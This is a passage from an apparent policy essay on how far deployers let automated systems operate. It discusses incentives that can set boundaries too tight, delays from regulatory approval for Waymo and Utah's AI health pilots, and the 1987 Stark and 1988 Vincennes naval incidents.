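Deployers also narrow their boundaries, or keep them small, without being forced to, as Britain did with some attacks over Iraq and Waymo has done in Houston. The incentive model can even produce a boundary that is too tight. In the invented example, a deployer that bears all the harm but receives only half the benefit, because its patients or passengers enjoy the rest, stops at 3.3, well short of 5. Strict liability could have this effect on a cheap refill service, which earns a few dollars from a patient who might otherwise have gone without heart medicine.

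Outside approval takes time, and the people who wait for it seldom appear in safety records. Waymo waited almost nine months for its second approval for the areas that California's vehicle agency had cleared in November 2025. Zach Boyd, who directs the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, defends the pilots by citing long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. These problems are real and show a need for more care, but they don't show that an AI system provides it safely. In an early status report on Doctronic, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office wrote that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

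In war, holding back an automatic system can be fatal within seconds. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx gun could have fired at them automatically, but the crew had left it in standby, and 37 sailors died. The US Navy then revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains need not wait to be attacked before defending their ships. In July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. People made that decision during a fight with Iranian gunboats, and the revised rules were only one of several causes. The loss of the Stark was strong evidence that captains needed to react faster to missiles, but no evidence that they could identify an aircraft correctly in the time they had.
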